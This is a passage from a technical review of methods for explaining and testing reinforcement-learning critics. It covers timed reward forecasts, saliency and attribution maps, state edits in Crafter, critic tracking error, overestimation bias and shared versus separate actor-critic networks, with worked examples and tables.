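The loss is the average squared difference between the outputs and their targets. As with component rewards, every target uses the next action with the highest total value. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the total alone, but the outputs did not converge to the right split. A loss on the total alone can't penalize a network for putting the right reward at the wrong time.

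For long tasks, one output can cover several steps. Grouping the steps in pairs would turn the "down" row into 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81. This keeps the network small but loses the exact timing within each pair.

Towers and colleagues added the new outputs to existing agents that played three Atari games using DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. They trained a student for each agent, first on a million steps from the original agent's replay buffer and then on four million steps of play. An extra loss kept the student's choices close to the original's. In one run with N = 25, the students scored slightly higher than the agents they copied.

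| Game | Original agent | Student with TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. Increasing N did not noticeably harm performance in the tests, so the explanations used N = 40.

In these games the agents trained on rewards of 0 or 1, so after removing the discount, each output estimates the probability of scoring on that step. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected to score every 8 or 9 steps. The first two predictions were sharp, at 6 and 15 steps, but the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. In Breakout, the expected rewards came about 15 steps apart. In Seaquest, a submarine game, comparing two actions showed that firing brought a reward slightly sooner but didn't affect later ones.

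Towers and colleagues support these patterns mainly by noting that they fit how the games work. A stronger test would compare predicted and actual reward times over many episodes. Another problem, as with component critics added by retraining, is that the timings describe the student rather than the original agent, although the two had similar total values. Towers and colleagues also give a version for state values, which would suit a PPO critic, but they tested only DQN.

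### Predicting events under a fixed policy

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* also splits the future into steps, but it leaves the agent alone. The policy is frozen, and a separate "explainer" learns how likely an event is at each future step. Let Q_h(s,a) be the expected number of times the event happens in the next *h* steps. The update is

Q_h(s,a) ← Q_h(s,a) + α[o + γQ_{h−1}(s′,a′) − Q_h(s,a)]

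where *o* is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, a′ is the policy's choice in the next state, and Q₀ = 0. The error in square brackets plays the role of a loss. With γ = 1, as in the experiments, the probability of the event on exactly the tenth step is Q₁₀ − Q₉.

The estimate for each horizon bootstraps only from the estimate for the next shorter one, so no estimate feeds back into itself. The researchers prove that estimates stored in a table converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and the learning rates shrink suitably. The explainer can also learn about actions the policy would not choose, which lets a user ask why the agent rejected them.

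They tested the method on a taxi that burns fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. They trained the policy for 500,000 steps, then trained one explainer for each of six events, including pickup, drop-off and running out of fuel, using 5 million steps and a horizon of 30.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first, collect the passenger at about step 18 or later, and finish between steps 23 and 29. A single value for each state would not have shown this change of plan. In another state, the policy's preferred move had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6, according to the explainers. The alternative carried a similar risk and took longer, which explains the policy's choice. Seeing this might lead a designer to reconsider the penalty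 for running out.

The taxi world is small, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and compare them with the explainer's estimates. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, and they judged the explanations reliable. However, the largest error, averaged over ten runs, ranged across events from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for other actions. An explanation of why the agent rejected an action could therefore be badly wrong even if the explainer is accurate on average.

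### Expected and simulated futures

The explainer learns from the environment after the policy is fixed, and the researchers score it by how well it predicts what happens. Its predictions could be perfect even if the agent's own critic were badly wrong. Temporal policy decomposition therefore provides much the same information as running the policy many times, whereas belief maps and TRD split the estimates that the agent itself learned from.

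Running the policy forward is the more direct way to find out what it will do, and it needs no retraining. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) simulates both the agent's policy and an alternative that a user asks about, then describes the differences in words. It gets a single path by taking the most probable next state at each step, which can mislead when chance matters. If a character has to make four jumps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the simulated path has it clearing all four, but it will do that only 41% of the time.

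To avoid retraining the agent, *TalkToAgent* uses simulation to split an action value by both reward component and time. Because the results come from simulation, they describe the policy, not the critic.

Simulation also depends on an accurate model of the environment. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. For MuZero, an agent that plans by simulating moves in a learned model, access to its plans raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. For two agents that don't plan explicitly, simulating them in an accurate learned model worked even better. When the researchers made the model less accurate, predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans. Part of this difference may come from the agents, because the two approaches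 were tested on different kinds. When predicting whether the agent would reach a marked square, neither approach consistently lost less accuracy than the other.

An agent's expected future can differ from its simulated future for several reasons, and only some of them are faults in the critic.

| Cause | The learned expectation reflects | A simulation reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Small replay buffer | The outcomes that happened to be stored | The simulator's true odds |
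| Environment changed after training | The old environment | The new one |
| Coarse view of the state | An average over similar situations | One exact situation |
| Training stopped early | Starting values and older policies | The current policy |
| A single run in a random environment | An average over outcomes | One outcome |

Averaging many simulations removes the last cause. Running them in the training environment, from the same mix of situations the agent saw there, removes the second and third. What remains is the critic's error, and a consistent belief map can show where it comes from. The critic's value is the sum of expected visits times rewards, and the true value is the sum of actual visits times rewards, so

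value error = sum of (expected visits − actual visits) × reward

Comparing a value estimate with a Monte Carlo value gives only the total error. In the invented blackjack example, the critic predicts an 80% chance of going bust after hitting on 15, but the true rate is 54%. With a reward of −1 for going bust, this mistake alone lowers the critic's estimate for hitting by 0.26. The analyst can then check the replay buffer for the unlucky hands.

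## Testing which features of a situation move the critic

Belief maps and timed forecasts trace a value estimate to the future the agent expects. An analyst can also test which features of the present state the estimate depends on by changing the critic's input and recording what happens to the output. This requires only an ordinary one-output critic and can be done after training.

### Saliency maps of a critic

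The gradient and blurring methods that Michaud and colleagues used on reward models also work on a critic. Gradients take the least compute, but they show only how the critic's estimate responds to slight changes in the input. If the critic's response to a coin has levelled off, the gradient at the coin is close to zero, even if deleting the coin would halve the estimate.

Blurring part of the screen makes a larger change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Other researchers cover a region with grey or paint over an object with the background colour.

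Greydanus and colleagues mapped which regions of the screen mattered most to the actor and which to the critic, and the two maps were generally very different. In Breakout, the actor's map came to centre on the ball and paddle, while the critic's map highlighted the far left of the brick wall, where the agent was about to dig a tunnel. A ball that gets through the tunnel scores quickly by bouncing between the ceiling and the top of the wall. The highlight appeared within 20 frames and lasted for the next 70. A map of the critic is therefore poor evidence about what guides the agent's next move.

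They also tested the saliency maps on a case with a known answer. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves and encoded the expert's next move in a few pixels at the top of the screen. Control agents saw random values there. Both groups played at or above human level and their play looked alike, but the saliency maps showed which agents were using the hints. Because these agents learned by imitation, the test validates the maps for policies but not for critics.

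Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps suggest explanations without testing them. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested some explanations of this kind. A map from their own Breakout agent highlighted the tunnel, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when they moved it, but the highlight weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. The map may have been accurate for the original screen, but it did not support a claim about tunnels in general.

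In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlighting on the score stayed much the same. Similar saliency maps can therefore accompany quite different behaviour. The researchers also found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly it was highlighted, either when they measured the distances or when they moved the enemies, although closer enemies had seemed to stand out more.

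Blurring part of the screen also creates an image that the game never produces, so the network's output for it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the game's state instead and letting the game draw the new screen. They would use saliency maps only to generate hypotheses.

### Attribution through a hidden layer

Pixel maps show which parts of an image a critic is sensitive to, but not what it detects there. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for features in a hidden layer that respond to objects. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted.

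The critic can be written as V = F(a), where *a* is the list of activations in the chosen layer. Scoring an activation by multiplying it by the gradient of F, the obvious method, fails when F has levelled off. For example, if F rises with a single activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 2 is 0. The score is therefore 0, even though this activation accounts for the whole of F.

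Hilton and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients, which scales the activations up from zero and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution = a × average of ∇F(αa), for α from 0 to 1

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to V − F(0), the critic's value estimate minus what it would output if the layer's activations were all zero.

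The researchers grouped the layer's channels into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the image patches that activated it most. The labels included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The labels are approximate. For example, the coin feature also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen, which indicates that the agent is moving right at full speed.

The researchers looked for mistakes by checking the attributions at steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates. At one step, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

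They tested the labels by editing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a given feature. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed because of each hazard.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

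Each edit mainly affected the hazard it targeted. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the 0.97%. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The failure rates measure the policy, which shared every layer with the critic except the final outputs, so the edits confirm what the feature detects but don't measure how much the value estimate depends on it.

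The sign of an attribution can also mislead. The buzzsaw feature sometimes had positive attribution in one place and negative attribution right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens because some features nearly always appear together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always a coin and a long wall. The critic could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods give the same estimate on every normal level, so telling them apart requires a level where the coin appears without the wall.

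Training on more varied levels seems to make a network's features easier to interpret. In a network trained on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, and Hilton and colleagues call their explanation for the difference "highly unproven".

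### Edited states and expected orderings

The most direct way to test whether a feature affects a critic's value estimate is to change only that feature. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this with a PPO critic trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures on a new map each episode. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting iron. It also gains 0.1 for every point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for every point of health it loses.

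The agent has no memory. It sees nearby tiles and its own inventory as symbols instead of pixels, so an edit can replace a diamond with stone without disturbing anything else. The researchers took a checkpoint from 10 billion steps into training, recorded 10,000 new episodes and applied the following procedure:

1. Select recorded states that have the property of interest.
2. Make several versions of each state, changing only the features under test.
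3. Use the rules of the game to decide how the versions' values should be ordered.
4. Run the frozen critic on every version and count how often its outputs match the expected ordering.

Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues used states one step before the agent collected its first diamond, when it was facing the diamond and had the pickaxe in its inventory. They made four versions of each state (with both the diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, and neither) and expected the version with both to have the highest value. The iron test works the same way with a stone pickaxe.

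The inventory test swapped the inventories of two states from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and the other four-fifths of the way through. The water test used states from five steps before the agent drank. It set health to 2 or 9 and the agent's internal water level to 0 or 9, then left the visible water in place or replaced it with grass. The food test did the same with cows.

| Test | Cases | Expected result | Success rate | Random ordering |
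|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,483 | Diamond plus iron pickaxe has the highest of four values | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | 6,567 | Iron plus stone pickaxe has the highest of four values | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | 1,883 | A ripe, edible plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 99.31% | 50% |
| Inventory | 10,000 | The late inventory lowers the value of both the early and the late state | 89.1% | 25% |
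| Water | 9,473 | Visible water adds the most value when health and water level are both low | 82.25% | 23% |
| Food | 9,692 | A visible cow adds the most value when health and food level are both low | 83.24% | 23% |

The last two chance rates are slightly below 25% because the largest of the four differences must also be positive. Most failures in those tests involved health. Visible water added more value at a low water level than at a high one in 98.47% of low-health states, but it added more value at low health than at high health in only 85.63% of low-water states.

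Beating chance by this much is less conclusive than it looks, because thousands of states tested on a critic from one training run are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent trials. An untrained critic that happens to add a little value for any diamond and a little for any pickaxe would pass the diamond test in every state. One that happens to subtract a little for either would fail in every state. The average over many such critics is 25%, but any single critic scores 0% or 100%.

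Naderi and colleagues also ran the orderings on earlier checkpoints. Success rates were noisy at first but rose as the agent became able to collect each item, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

### Why the agent walked into lava

The critic's estimates start high in each episode, then fall quickly and stay near zero. The inventory test suggests that a critic without memory can track progress from what the agent is carrying. The more the agent carries, the more achievements it has probably completed, and the fewer rewards are left.

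Discounting also keeps the estimates low. In one episode, the agent had nearly every achievement except the diamond by step 300, and it found the diamond at step 610. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 310 steps away adds only 0.04 to the value. Even a perfect critic would have estimated a value near zero at step 300, although the diamond was the largest reward left.

A critic that uses a proxy for progress, such as inventory, can predict better and still misdirect the policy. *CaPtain* (2026) describes a critic for robots controlled by a language model. Giving this critic counts of the policy's own actions raised its AUC for ranking attempts by eventual success from 0.773 to 0.862 in states before the robot had grasped anything. But the counts were a proxy for elapsed time, so the critic assigned blame to steps on which the robot was only looking around. The researchers removed the counts.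 Something similar could happen in Crafter. If picking up a second piece of wood earns no reward but lowers the value estimate, the prediction error on that step is negative, and the update discourages gathering wood.

Because the values were low, Naderi and colleagues looked at how episodes ended. The agent walked into lava in 69.0% of them. It did so in 78.0% of the episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% of the others. Lava ends the episode without any negative reward, whereas starvation gives a reward of -0.1 for each point of health lost. Recovering a lost point gives +0.1, but this reward is discounted because it comes later. Losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later therefore lowers the return by about 0.01.

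Training could reinforce this behaviour through the prediction error. Entering lava gives no reward and the next value is 0, so δ = 0 + 0 − V(s). If the critic's estimate just before the step is −0.05, the error is +0.05, and PPO makes the step into lava more likely. The estimate was negative just before 71.84% of lava deaths. In 99.2% of them, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below, and in 57.2% the agent still had full health.

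Naderi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent recognized its coming decline and chose to end the episode. The agent may instead have been careless. It loses almost no future reward by dying late in an episode, so training gave it little reason to avoid lava then. The figures on low supplies would be more informative if compared with the same figures for late-game states where the agent stayed away from lava.

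The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. It stopped ending episodes this way and did significantly better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. The result supports the diagnosis that the original reward didn't penalise death enough, but it doesn't settle whether the original behaviour was deliberate, because a penalty would also teach a careless agent to avoid dying. The comparison uses only one training run of each kind, with different learning-rate schedules, so some of the improvement may have another cause.

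### Does the critic contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has an implicit world model, meaning that it has learned how the environment works as a by-product of predicting return. They argue that a critic that had learned only correlations would value a diamond whether or not the agent had a pickaxe, while one that had learned the need for a pickaxe would value the diamond only when the agent had one.

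The tested ordering does not distinguish a critic that knows the rule from one that just adds value for each item. The table gives invented values for both.

| State | Critic that knows the rule | Critic that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pickaxe only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Both critics give the highest value to the state with both items, so both pass. They differ in the interaction between the items, V(both) − V(diamond only) − V(pickaxe only) + V(neither), which is 1 for the first critic and 0 for the second. Calculating it requires only the critic's output for each of the four edited states.

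Attribution can also fail to distinguish the critic that has learned the rule from the critic that adds. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every possible order of the features. The diamond's value is 0.5 for both critics, because it adds either 0 or 1 in the first critic, depending on whether it comes first or second, and 0.5 in either position in the second critic.

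Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, also warn against confusing three things an explanation might address: the agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. A Shapley value computed on a critic explains a prediction. It doesn't show how the agent's actual return would change if the agent could not see the diamond.

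One remedy is to give each pair of features its own term in the value estimator. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fit an estimator that can include such terms, so that the importance of a pair can be read separately from that of each feature. They tested it on a taxi game.

The inventory result makes it likely that the critic in Crafter has learned a real interaction between the diamond and the iron pickaxe. If carrying more items usually lowers the estimate, a critic that only added up the separate effects of each feature would value a diamond with a pickaxe below a diamond without one, and would fail the test. This evidence is indirect, because the swaps changed all 12 inventory entries at once and the effect of the iron pickaxe alone might differ.

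Even so, recognizing a combination of features is much less than having a world model in the usual sense, which predicts what will happen next. The critic could pass the test by learning that facing a diamond with an iron pickaxe means a reward of 1 is imminent. Every diamond state in the test came one step before that reward, and Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test distant diamonds.

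A harder test would require the critic to combine several steps. An agent beside a table and a furnace, with the materials for an iron pickaxe, could make the tool and then mine the diamond. A critic that modelled crafting should therefore value the diamond even before the agent has the pickaxe. To avoid confounding their comparison, the researchers excluded the 21 diamond states in which the agent carried these materials.

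Another problem is that in the diamond, iron and plant tests, the version expected to get the highest value is always the recorded state, and the others are always edited. A critic that gave lower values to unfamiliar combinations would pass these tests without having learned any rule. The inventory test avoids this problem because the recorded state should have the higher value early in the episode and the lower value late in it. In the other tests, the researchers could check for the problem by making an equally unusual edit that should not affect the value.

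Unfamiliar states can also push value estimates upwards. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained Q-learning agents on their own version of Amidar, then started them in states that could not have occurred in training. Some states had a missing enemy, and others had a piece of track already filled in. In one example, filling in one piece of track cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten. Compared with the returns the agent went on to collect, its value estimates had small errors centred on zero in normal play but were consistently too high in the altered states.

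Naderi and colleagues compared the critic's outputs only with one another, so their success rates do not measure whether the values were accurate. Monte Carlo runs from the edited states would test this, but experimenters would first have to decide what history an edited state represents. When Naderi and colleagues removed the iron pickaxe, the game's hidden record still listed it as made, so making another would earn no reward. The critic cannot see that record, and in training, an agent without an iron pickaxe had usually not made one yet and could still earn that reward.

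The expected orderings have a similar weakness, since they describe what a sensible player should value rather than what this policy will earn. If the policy is about to walk into lava, nearby water won't increase its return, so an accurate critic would violate the expected ordering.

A failed test can be hard to interpret, as the results for stone show. Collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe, so by the logic of the diamond test, the critic should assign stone a higher value when the agent has the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues report that the critic typically assigns a higher value when the agent lacks it, and they list this as a limitation of their method for common resources. These estimates may well be correct, because an agent without a wood pickaxe usually has yet to earn the rewards for making one and for collecting its first stone.

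## What goes wrong when critic and policy are learned together

Editing a state can reveal what a critic responds to, but the policy trained alongside it may respond to something else. The policy determines which states the critic is trained on, and the critic's estimates help determine how the policy changes. This mutual dependence produces several kinds of error, and it lets the two networks learn different proxies for the same reward.

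### The critic follows a changing policy

A critic has to predict the return of the current policy, which changes after every round of training. In the original pit example, with no penalty for falling, the character jumps 75% of the time and the edge of the pit has a true value of 6. Suppose that in each later round, the chance of jumping rises by 5 percentage points and the critic closes half the gap between its estimate and the new true value.

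| Round | Chance of jumping | True value | Critic's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 85% | 6.8 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 90% | 7.2 | 6.85 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 95% | 7.6 | 7.225 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 100% | 8 | 7.6125 | 0.3875 |

The gap approaches 0.4, the amount by which the true value rises each round. It starts to shrink only when the policy stops improving. A critic saved partway through a successful run therefore tends to underestimate the true value, and one saved while the policy is getting worse tends to overestimate it.

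*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) calls the critic's distance from the current policy's value the tracking error. In its analysis, this error controls how much bias imperfect advantage estimates add to the policy update. The theorem covers critics trained on complete returns, so the problem can arise without bootstrapping.

An analyst can estimate how far the critic lags behind the policy by freezing the policy and training a copy of the critic on fresh runs. Any error that disappears came from lag or from too little training.

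### How inaccurate critics are in practice

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, compared critics' value estimates with true values on simulated robots trained with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. In each round, they collected 2,048 steps and trained the critic on them for ten passes. On held-out steps, the critic's estimates were close to the targets it was trained to match but about 50% off the true values.

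A critic can match its targets and still be wrong because the targets contain its own earlier estimates. Suppose every estimate in a never-ending task is too high by 10. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the values Ilyas and colleagues used, the new targets are too high by about 8.3 on average, so a critic that fitted them perfectly would remove only 17% of its error in that round.

Bootstrapping is probably not the whole explanation, because the critic was also close to the actual returns on the steps used for training. It may have partly memorized the returns in each small batch, including the part due to chance. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) likewise distinguishes fitting a sampled return from matching the policy's true value. The plots also label the 50% as an error against returns, so some of it may be due to chance in individual runs.

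Despite these errors, the critic was useful, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. It helped because it serves partly as a baseline, a number subtracted from the return to reduce noise in the policy update. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the standard result that a baseline depending only on the state does not change the average update.

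The pit shows why. Let a single parameter control the chance of jumping, now 75%. In the usual parameterization, raising it by a small amount changes the logarithm of the probability of jumping by 0.25 times that amount and the logarithm of the probability of walking by −0.75 times it. Each sampled action pushes the parameter by that factor times (return − b), where b is the baseline. The average returns are 8 for jumping and 0 for walking, so the average push is

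0.75 × 0.25 × (8 − b) + 0.25 × (−0.75) × (0 − b) = 1.5

The terms in b cancel, so training pushes the policy towards jumping equally hard on average whether the critic outputs 6 or −100 at the edge. The baseline affects only the noise in that push, and the true value does not always give the least noise. Ignoring chance in the returns, a baseline of 2 gives a push of exactly 1.5 whether the agent jumps or walks, while the true value of 6 gives 0.5 for a jump and 4.5 for a walk.

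In the robot experiments, a more accurate value function, fitted to five million steps, reduced the noise much more than the critic did. Marchesini and Amato (2023) also found, in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, that critics get stuck in poor solutions and fit actual returns poorly. They searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for one that fitted better, which improved both the predictions and the agents' returns. Some of the error is therefore avoidable, but an agent's high score is weak evidence that its critic is accurate.

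### States the policy does not visit

A PPO critic trains only on states the current policy reached in the latest batch. For any other state, its value estimate comes from generalization or is left over from training on an older policy.

If the critic underestimates a state's value, the policy can learn to avoid that state, and the critic then gets no data to correct the error. Suppose the critic values the far side of the pit at −1 instead of 8, and λ = 0, so that the policy learns only from one-step errors. Jumping looks worse than walking into the pit, which is worth 0. The policy learns to walk, and the critic no longer gets data from the far side. If the estimate were too high, the policy would keep jumping and the critic would have a chance to learn the true value. A λ close to 1 makes this problem less likely, because the jump then gets direct credit for the coin.

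*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) shows how much a critic's training data can matter when the policy stays fixed. The researchers trained agents on five simulated tasks for 100,000 steps, froze each policy and trained new critics from scratch. One critic learned only from stored steps, while the other also used runs simulated in a learned model of the environment. They checked both critics against the true values of 256 state-action pairs, measured with 2,048 real runs from each pair.

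The critic limited to stored steps had significantly larger errors, especially early in its training. The simulated runs also gave the other critic more data, so better coverage may not explain the whole difference. All the test pairs came from stored steps, so the experiment doesn't measure how wrong a critic is about states the agent never reached, which are often the states an analyst creates by editing.

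### Why choosing the highest estimate pushes values upward

Q-learning builds its targets from the highest action value in the next state. This turns random errors into a consistent overestimate. Suppose a state has two actions, each truly worth 10, and the critic independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 12 three times in four and 8 only once in four:

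0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11

The target is therefore too high by 1 on average. With ten such actions, it would be too high by almost 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves a general version of this for states where all actions are equally good. If the errors sum to zero and are not all zero, at least one must be positive, so the highest estimate is too high.

Bootstrapping passes overestimates back to earlier states. If each state adds an average overestimate of 1, a state's total error is 1 + γ × (error in the next state). At γ = 0.99, this can grow to 100 in a never-ending task. Underestimates spread less easily because, as *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains, the agent tends to select actions whose values are too high.

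Many actor-critic algorithms train the policy to find actions with high Q-values instead of taking an explicit maximum. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) attributes the upward bias in their value estimates to the policy exploiting the critic's errors. The critic is then most likely to be wrong about the actions the agent prefers. PPO is less prone to this bias because its critic estimates state values and its targets come from actions the policy sampled.

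The usual remedies train two critics. Double Q-learning chooses an action with one critic and uses the other to estimate that action's value. Clipped double Q-learning takes the lower of the two critics' values. If the critics make independent errors of the kind described above, the average targets are as follows.

| Method | Average target | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate from one critic | 11 | 10 |
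| Choose with one critic, evaluate with the other | 10 | 10 |
| Choose with one critic, take the lower of the two values | 9.5 | 10 |

In practice, critics learn from the same data, so their errors are rarely independent. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) reports that double Q-learning reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it, and introduced the clipped method for actor-critic agents. Clipping can overcorrect, and *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2022) reports large underestimates. Researchers are still trying to balance overestimation and underestimation, for example in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025).

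Differences in training complicate comparisons of value estimates between agents. One agent's estimates may be lower than another's because it expects less reward, or because its training used the lower of two critics' estimates.

### Shared features and separate features

The actor and critic often share most of their layers, with one output for actions and another for value. This saves computation, but the same features must serve both outputs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no minimal set of features can serve both.

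Suppose an agent on an assembly line accepts or rejects one part at a time. It earns more for correct decisions than for mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective. If the agent always decides correctly, its critic needs only the number of parts remaining, because the agent will judge the current part correctly either way. Features that contain only that number would not distinguish a good part from a defective one, so a policy using them could do no better than reject every part.

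To see whether trained networks specialize like this, Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate networks on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. Below, Z is a network's features at one step and Z′ is its features at the next. The percentages give the change for PPO relative to the shared network.

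| Measure | What the features reveal | Separate policy | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L) | Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; V) | The return the agent goes on to collect | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features came to carry more information about the level and about how one state leads to the next, and less about the agent's actions. The policy's features changed in the opposite direction on all three. These are relative changes, so the 324% does not mean that the critic's features mostly encode consecutive states. The researchers estimated these quantities approximately, using distances between feature vectors in samples of 4,096 steps.

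Level information matters because it lets a policy memorize levels. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much return a policy can lose on average when it moves from its training levels to the full range of levels. The bound is proportional to the square root of the level information in the policy's features, so reducing that information by 20% lowers the bound by about 11%. Identifying the level helps a critic more than a policy, since the return depends on what lies ahead in that level.

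Separating the critic and policy networks also improved performance, and not just by adding parameters. A PPO agent with separate networks outperformed one with a shared network and four times as many parameters.

### How the critic influences the data

Surprisingly, the table shows that the policy's features contained 37% more information about value after separation, even though nothing then trained them to predict it. The only remaining link between the networks was the advantages computed from the critic's estimates.

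Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The advantages might teach the policy to extract more value information from each screen, or lead it to visit states whose screens contain more of that information. To distinguish these, the researchers divided the value information in the policy's features by the amount in the screens. This share was 89% with a shared network and 90% with separate ones, a difference well within the margin of error, while the amount in the screens rose. The policy was apparently extracting the same share from more informative screens. But a share of 89% has little room to rise, so the test could have missed a small increase in extraction.

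Experiments that changed only the critic's training also support the second explanation. MICo is an additional training objective that makes distances between features reflect differences in value. In most cases, applying it to the critic made the collected screens more informative about value and about the next screen. For PPO, it also hurt the agent's performance. Training the policy's features to predict advantages made little difference by itself, but adding it to MICo sharply improved performance and reduced the value information in the screens.

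Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic biases the policy towards collecting data that makes the critic's task easier. They attribute this to the critic's role as a baseline, but a baseline alone cannot change the average update, as the pit calculation showed. The bias may instead come from the later value estimates that enter the advantages when λ is below 1.

The bias also affects tests of the critic. If the policy tends to visit states whose returns are easier to predict, the critic will look more accurate on logged states than on a broader selection of states.

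### Phasic policy gradient

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) trains the policy's features to predict value only during an auxiliary phase, which it runs after several rounds of PPO updates. This phase uses the pooled data from all those rounds. It also trains the critic further and penalizes changes to the policy's action probabilities. If the policy and critic are separate networks, the policy network has an extra output for predicting value.

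The next table compares the designs. The last two columns give the share of the screens' information that the policy's features retained.

| Design | When value prediction trains the policy's features | Value information | Level information |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared | Every update | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| PPO, separate | Never | 90.1% | 52.3% |
| PPG, shared | Auxiliary phase | 85.9% | 70.0% |
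| PPG, separate | Auxiliary phase, through the extra output | 94.1% | 75.5% |

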